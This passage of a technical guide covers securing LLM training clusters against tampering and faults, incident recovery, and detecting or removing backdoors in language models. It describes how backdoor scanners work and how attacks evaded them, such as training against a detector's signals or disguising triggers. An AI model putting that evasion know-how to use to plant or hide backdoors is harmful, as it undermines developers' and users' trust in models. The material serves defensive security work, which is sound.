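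Krum needs at least 2f + 3 workers to tolerate f malicious ones, so one malicious worker requires four honest ones. If a fourth honest worker sends 1.1, each score is the sum of the squared distances to the two nearest gradients. The score for 1.1 is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, the lowest of the five, so Krum selects 1.1. The score for −7.0 is about 125.

The rule also relies on honest gradients being close together. Dang and colleagues explain that robust rules become less reliable when workers have different kinds of data, because honest gradients can then look like outliers. Shuffling the dataset largely avoids this in a single cluster, but the rule could still discard the gradient from a worker with a batch of unusual examples.

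Krum fits poorly with the way large clusters train. An all-reduce combines gradients as they travel, so no machine has them all separately. Collecting eight gradients for a 7-billion-parameter model would take 112 GB of memory. If the machines split the parameters among themselves, each one normally handles only its own piece of the combined gradient, but Krum needs distances between complete gradients. The machines would have to keep the workers' contributions separate, calculate partial distances and add them up before any of them could update its parameters. If each machine applied Krum only to its own piece, the selected pieces could come from different workers.

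The median is easier to adapt because the machine that owns a piece needs only the workers' values for that piece. But if workers hold different layers, neither rule works unless several workers compute gradients for the same layer.

Both rules assume that most workers are honest, but a malicious package or an altered job usually affects every worker. Baruch and colleagues also showed that small, consistent changes can get past robust rules. For a cluster under one operator's control, recording each worker's gradient size and investigating outliers is usually more useful than replacing the average with a robust rule.

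### Hardware faults that look like tampering

A replay may fail to match the original run because of faulty hardware rather than an attack. Chips sometimes compute wrong results without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites a report in which Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 to this problem. Google estimated that it occurred every week or two while training Gemini.

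Ma and colleagues studied 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. They trained the same model on each faulty machine and on a healthy one, using software that kept the order of operations the same, so any difference had to come from the hardware. In the worst case, the error in the gradient was 5.1% of the gradient's size. During pretraining, the loss looked the same on both machines while the parameters drifted steadily apart. One machine worked correctly for 450 steps before its model began to drift. In a fine-tuning experiment, the loss on another machine jumped near the end, and the finished model got every test question wrong.

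An attacker who edits parameters in memory could leave the same evidence as a hardware fault: a normal loss, no error message and a model that differs from the replay. One way to tell them apart is to run the same step, with clean code, on the suspect machine and on a healthy one. If only the suspect machine gives a wrong result, the cause is more likely its hardware than a malicious package, which would have moved with the job. But an intruder with root access to that machine could also cause the wrong result, and a correct result doesn't rule out a hardware fault, since many are intermittent.

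Some checks designed to catch faults are of little use against attackers. One adds checksums to matrix multiplications to reveal wrong results. Ma and colleagues found that it didn't detect real faults reliably. It would also accept a poisoned batch, because the GPU multiplies the poisoned numbers correctly. Altenbernd and colleagues' method looks for potentially harmful updates and recomputes the latest step when it finds one. It worked on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, but an attacker could keep the changes small enough to avoid the recomputation. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) recomputes only the part of the model where faults did the most lasting damage and monitors or adjusts other values. This added 1.65% to 6.76% to the training time of two models with about 1 billion parameters or fewer, but it doesn't repeat most of the calculation.

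Ma and colleagues suggest a check that could catch both problems. An extra worker, called a shadow replica, picks one of the ordinary workers at each step, repeats its calculation and compares the gradients. If the choice is random and secret, and one of eight workers is sending false gradients, the chance of catching it within ten steps is

1 − (7/8)^10 ≈ 74%

The shadow replica adds about an eighth to the amount of computation. With 512 workers, it would add only 0.2%, but the chance of catching one bad worker within ten steps would fall to about 2%. To detect tampering as well as faults, the shadow replica must itself load the batch from the approved dataset and run its own clean copy of the code.

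| Check | Hardware faults | Tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing full copies of the model | Finds errors that affect one copy, but not a wrong gradient shared by all-reduce | The same |
| Checksums on matrix multiplications | Finds some | Misses poisoned data and altered code |
| Recomputing a step after a suspicious update | Finds large errors | Misses small changes, and repeats any malicious code |
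| Shadow replica | Finds wrong gradients from the worker it picks | The same, if its data and code are clean |
| Replay on another machine | Finds errors in the steps it covers | The same, if the records and code are reliable |

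## Recovering after a suspected compromise

If an alert turns out to be real, or a replay fails and faulty hardware isn't the cause, the operator has to repair the cluster and decide whether to trust the model. The order of work matters because some steps destroy evidence that others need:

1. Isolate the cluster without switching it off.
2. Copy memory and logs before anything restarts.
3. Revoke every credential that the intruder could have reached.
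4. Work out the earliest date on which the intruder could have entered.
5. Rebuild the machines from trusted images.
6. Decide which data, checkpoints and models to keep.

Official guidance covers only part of this. The response and recovery recommendations in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), from the US standards agency NIST, are general. They don't mention model training or explain how to copy memory. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency (NSA) and agencies from four countries, covers training data but not checkpoints or interrupted runs. The advice below on the subjects these documents omit is therefore based on how clusters work, not on an official procedure.

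### Stopping the intruder without losing evidence

Restarting a machine stops many kinds of malware, but it erases the machine's memory. That memory may hold the only evidence of a replaced loss function, or of a parameter edited on a worker that never saves a checkpoint. But while the machine stays on, the intruder may be able to copy the model, delete logs or overwrite checkpoints.

Nelson and colleagues advise balancing quick recovery against the need to investigate. They warn that deliberately letting an attacker continue under observation is dangerous because the attacker may break into other systems. They say the team should consult its lawyers before doing this.

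An operator can often contain an attack without losing the evidence in memory by cutting the network before the power. The operator first blocks all connections between the cluster and outside systems, including checkpoint storage, then freezes the training processes on every machine at about the same time. A frozen process stops computing but keeps its contents in main memory and GPU memory. If the operator freezes only one worker, or cuts the links between workers first, the running workers wait at the next all-reduce. Many jobs time out after some minutes and exit, which releases the memory.

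Automation can also destroy evidence. A scheduler may restart a failed job, and an autoscaler may remove a machine that looks idle. Hawkins recommends shutting down cloud machines on a schedule to give attackers less time on them. This is sensible in normal use, but the team has to suspend the schedule during an investigation.

Copying 1 TB of main memory at 2 GB per second takes a little over eight minutes. GPU memory usually needs a separate copy, since a virtual machine snapshot may leave it out. In the earlier example of a 7-billion-parameter model with eight full replicas, the parameters and optimizer state take 98 GB per worker, or 784 GB in total. The team should save all eight copies, because a difference between them is evidence, and an ordinary checkpoint doesn't record it.

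A suspect job's own checkpoint function is a poor way to copy the job's state, because malicious code in the same process could change what the function writes. An intruder with root access could also falsify a copy made by software on the machine. A copy made through the hypervisor is more reliable, if the intruder hasn't reached the hypervisor too.

The team should decide beforehand how long it will spend capturing memory, such as one hour, and when it will skip this step. Switching the machines off is better if the intruder is still destroying checkpoints by a route the team can't block, or if the intruder has put a cryptocurrency miner on a test cluster that holds no model worth keeping.

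### Logs and credentials

After copying memory, the team should copy the local disks, including Ray's job history, spill files and temporary folders. It should also save the logs of the cloud account and the storage service, which an intruder on the cluster may not have been able to change. The team should record a cryptographic hash of each copy and who handled it. It should stop automatic deletion, including the regular deletion of old model files that Hawkins recommends to limit what thieves can steal, because one of those files may be the only safe checkpoint.

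In cloud logs, Hawkins looks for an account that lists the stored models, reads one and writes a replacement within 24 hours. Another warning sign is an account that attaches a startup script to a notebook machine. For the model-tracking software MLflow, a lack of suspicious entries is evidence against an attack only if the team turned on the relevant request logs when it started the server.

While one person copies memory, a second can revoke credentials from a computer that has never connected to the cluster. The most urgent are the keys that can delete or overwrite checkpoints, followed by those that can start machines or change code. The team then needs to replace every credential that the intruder could have read in notebooks, environment variables and shared drives. A lack of suspicious activity on an account doesn't justify waiting, because thieves may hold a stolen key for days before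 using it, as in the intrusions that Wiz traced. Ray's shared token, however, has to wait until the team has copied the memory, because replacing it means restarting the cluster. Until then, the network block has to protect the cluster.

### Dating the entry and rebuilding the machines

The intruder may have entered before both the first alert and the oldest trace of their activity. For example, the oldest reverse shell may date from day 16 of a run, but the intruder used a key that a developer had published on day 12. The team then has to assume entry on day 12, unless reliable logs show that nobody used the key in between.

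Logs from the compromised machines can't justify a later entry date, because the intruder may have deleted the first entries. Logs that begin on day 14, for example, can't rule out an intrusion on day 12 or 13. The search should also cover machines that nobody has reported as compromised. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search can leave an attacker active elsewhere. Finding a laptop that was infected on day 9 would also make the entry date earlier.

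The team can then rebuild the cluster from images saved before the entry date, or from reviewed source code. An old image may contain the flaw that let the intruder in, so the team has to fix that flaw before reconnecting the network. Reinstalling the operating system doesn't clean the firmware of a management controller or network card. Nelson and colleagues say the hardware may need to be replaced if the attacker is highly sophisticated and the full extent of the attack is unknown. A team that rents machines can ask the provider for different ones.

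### Choosing a checkpoint

The last checkpoint before detection loses the least work, but it may contain the intruder's changes. A checkpoint is a safe place to resume only if it meets all these conditions:

- The job finished saving it before the earliest possible entry.
- Its fingerprint matches one that the job sent at the time to a log the intruder couldn't change.
- The data, code and starting model that produced it pass the same checks.
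- The team can load it without running code from the file.

A checkpoint's date alone doesn't show that it is safe to restore, because an intruder who enters on day 12 can replace the checkpoint from day 11 and give the new file the old date. The team should restore the latest checkpoint that passes verification, along with the optimizer state from the same moment.

### A 30-day run with an intruder

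Suppose the five-person team planned a 30-day run on its eight GPUs. An alert arrives at the end of day 20, and investigators find that the intruder could have entered as early as the start of day 12. The job saved a checkpoint every two hours, and the one from the end of day 11 meets all the conditions.

Resuming from day 11 discards nine days of work:

9 × 24 × 8 = 1,728 GPU-hours

At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, this costs about $5,200. The same nine days on 16,384 GPUs would cost about $10.6 million.

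Replaying all of days 12 to 20 takes as much computation as resuming from day 11, and it also requires good records and the ability to reproduce the original run exactly. If the result matches the recorded day-20 model, the team can keep that model; otherwise, it can continue from the clean one the replay produced. The advantage of a full replay is that the team learns whether the intruder altered the model, which matters if someone is already using a checkpoint from that period.

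A full replay can save time if the team runs it on a rented second cluster while training continues from day 20 on the first, rebuilt cluster. Excluding repair time, the run finishes on day 30 if the replay matches. If the replay fails only at the end, the team has wasted another nine days of computation and finishes on day 39, the same day as if it had resumed from day 11.

The team could instead replay each two-hour interval with 10% probability. If the intruder tampered with 20 of the 108 intervals, the team would catch at least one about 88% of the time, but a single altered interval would probably go undetected.

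| Choice | Extra compute | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Resume from day 11 | 9 days | The entry date is wrong, or the data or code was already bad |
| Replay all of days 12 to 20 | 9 days, or up to 18 if training continues meanwhile | The same |
| Replay 10% of the intervals | About 0.9 days | A short attack probably escapes |
| Test and keep the day-20 model | Probably hours | The test misses the backdoor |

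Resuming from day 11 is the best default for this team because it removes most of the doubt for only $5,200. For the owner of 16,384 GPUs, the choice depends much more on how well tests can find a backdoor.

### Searching for an unknown trigger

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme by IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Its teams found backdoors mainly through weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for unusual patterns in the parameters and works best on small models. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the backdoor. It takes more computation but was arguably more successful, especially as models grew. Finding a trigger doesn't prove that someone planted it, because the teams also found "natural" trojans, which are misleading shortcuts that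 a model learns by itself and that an attacker can exploit like a trigger.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) presents the most practical recent scanner, developed at Microsoft. It relies on models' tendency to memorize poisoned examples. The scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message and collects 510 outputs with different sampling settings. It looks for strings that recur in these outputs and puts each one in front of ordinary questions. A likely trigger makes the answers more predictable and very different from normal ones, and the model pays little attention to it while processing the rest of the question. The scanner then checks whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour. It often needs only part of the trigger.

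*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to look for a backdoor trigger without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the parameters of a trusted earlier version from those of the suspect and scores how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. It then compares these scores with those of about five clean fine-tuned models, because ordinary fine-tuning also changes some tokens' scores. The token that stands out most is probably part of the trigger.

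| Method | Backdoors found | Clean models flagged | Against attackers who know the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters | 36 of 41 with a fixed output, 5 of 6 that produced insecure code | 0 of 13 in the fixed-output test | Not tested |
| Khilar, two small models | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 16 with one evasion, 0 of 8 with another |

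These figures probably overstate what the methods would achieve after an intrusion. All 41 models in the fixed-output test had the same trigger. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still flag none of 13 about 5% of the time. More importantly, an intruder who edits parameters directly leaves no poisoned examples for the model to memorize. A model partway through pretraining may never have seen the text that comes before a user's message.

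Khilar's method seems to suit a team with a trusted day-11 checkpoint, but the experiments compared models before and after a small fine-tuning task, which changes a model far less than nine days of pretraining. One attack evaded the method by penalizing the model during poisoning for the signs the method checks for, and the backdoor still worked every time.

Other scanners have similar weaknesses. BAIT, which won the language-model track of the TrojAI competition, tries to reconstruct the attacker's intended output instead of the trigger. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that evading BAIT requires altering a large share of the training examples. But *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) found that a low-effort disguise reduced BAIT's success rate from 91% to 32%.

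A backdoor that evades a detector can be easier for the model's owner to notice by accident. In tests of *CSO-LLM* (2026), a detector for models that classify text, the trigger "fabulous magnificent" escaped detection in a model that judged whether reviews were positive. But other words also set off that backdoor, with a median success rate of 42%, compared with 13% for an ordinary trigger.

Triggers that depend on meaning are harder to find than fixed strings. Qin, Hua and colleagues, who already knew what the backdoor did, managed to work out such triggers in toy models but not in more realistic settings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner on a model whose trigger was an obsession with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor. This test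 was simpler than the full scanner, but it suggests that memorized examples may not surface when the trigger is a topic.

### Removing a backdoor

According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) showed that backdoors can survive fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (training on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour). Adversarial training even made the backdoors harder to detect.

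Specialized methods have since done better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a form of adversarial training that disturbs the model's internal activations improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes planting a second backdoor with a known trigger, then training the model to ignore that trigger. The training also weakened three unknown backdoors at once and, in another test, reduced the success of a two-part trigger to almost zero.

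These results come from backdoors that researchers planted themselves, so they could measure whether the removal had worked. The team in the example has no trigger to test with. Many of the experiments also use small models, such as the two 4-billion-parameter models in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026). Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model is still unsolved, and that defenders can't be certain a treated model is clean. Removal is therefore a reasonable extra precaution for a model the team can't retrain, but a poor substitute for a clean checkpoint.

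### Why a clean test doesn't prove a clean model

A test only shows how a model behaves on the inputs it covers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 125 trillion possible three-token triggers. Trying them all at a million per second would take about four years, and a trigger can be longer or depend on the input's meaning.

Scanners narrow the search by making assumptions about the backdoor, and an attacker can design one that violates them. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that one warning sign fell from 0.44 to 0.05 in some models when the test prompts no longer resembled the trigger. The detector still flagged every poisoned model, but a trigger that resembled no other phrase would have defeated that version of the test.

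Inspecting a model's activations also has limits. Simple classifiers applied to activations have detected backdoors as they activate, with near-perfect scores in controlled tests, but this helps only when the trigger is in the input. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers had planted a harmless trigger during pretraining, a Latin phrase that made the model switch from English to French. Classifiers applied to the model's activations still identified the language as English through most of the later layers, so a defence that looked for French there would have missed the backdoor.

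Khilar also cites proofs that an attacker can hide some backdoors from any efficient test, even one with access to all the parameters. The proofs concern simpler networks and image models, and assume the attacker constructs the parameters directly. An intruder with access to a cluster's memory could do that in principle, though the proofs don't provide a method for doing it to a large language model in training.

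The value of a clean result therefore depends on whether the scanner can find this particular kind of backdoor. Suppose the team estimates a 10% chance that the intruder planted one, and the scanner never raises a false alarm. The table shows the chance that a backdoor remains after a clean scan, calculated with the earlier formula for unreported attacks. The last column divides the $5,200 cost of nine days by that chance, assuming that resuming from day 11 would eliminate the risk.

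| Scanner's detection rate | Chance of a backdoor after a clean result | Resuming from day 11 is worthwhile if a backdoor would cost more than |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 1.3% | $390,000 |
| 32% | 7% | $74,000 |
| 0% | 10% | $52,000 |

For a cluster with 16,384 GPUs, the amounts in the last column would be 2,048 times as large. An intruder skilled enough to alter a model in memory may well know the published scanners, so the last row is the most prudent one to use.

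### When to retrain

The team should go back to a checkpoint from before the entry if any of these is true:

- The intruder could write to the training process, its data or its code, and the team can't replay the whole period.
- A replay gives a different result, and tests on healthy hardware don't explain why.
- A checkpoint or data file from the period doesn't match its independent fingerprint.
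- A scanner finds a working trigger. Removing that one backdoor wouldn't show that there are no others.

If no checkpoint meets the conditions, or the starting model is suspect, the team has to start over. It can reasonably keep the current model if reliable records show that the intruder never reached the training machines, data or code, or if a full replay of the training run matches. It might also keep the model for an experiment in which a backdoor could do little harm, as long as nobody later builds a product on that model.

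Retraining works only if the data is clean. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) tested cases where only some of the poisoned examples had been found. Retraining without those examples corrected 41% of the poison's effect, because the remaining ones reintroduced the backdoor. The paper's own method, which edits the trained model instead, corrected 94%. If the team can't tell which examples the intruder changed, it should restore the whole dataset from a version saved before the intrusion.

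The most useful guidance here comes from the NSA, which recommends keeping training data in a signed, append-only database and checking the database's certificate before each run. If the check fails, the developer should stop training and audit the whole database. Two of the NSA's other recommendations are less suitable for backdoors. It suggests diluting a small amount of poisoned data with clean data, but Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share. It also treats sudden changes in a model's performance as a sign of an attack and slow ones as natural drift, but a well-designed backdoor may cause neither.

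The team also has to trace every copy and fine-tuned version of the checkpoints from days 12 to 20. It should withdraw any in use until it has decided what to do with the original, and tell the people who received them. One copy of each suspect checkpoint should stay in isolated storage, because a better scanner may later find what today's tests missed.
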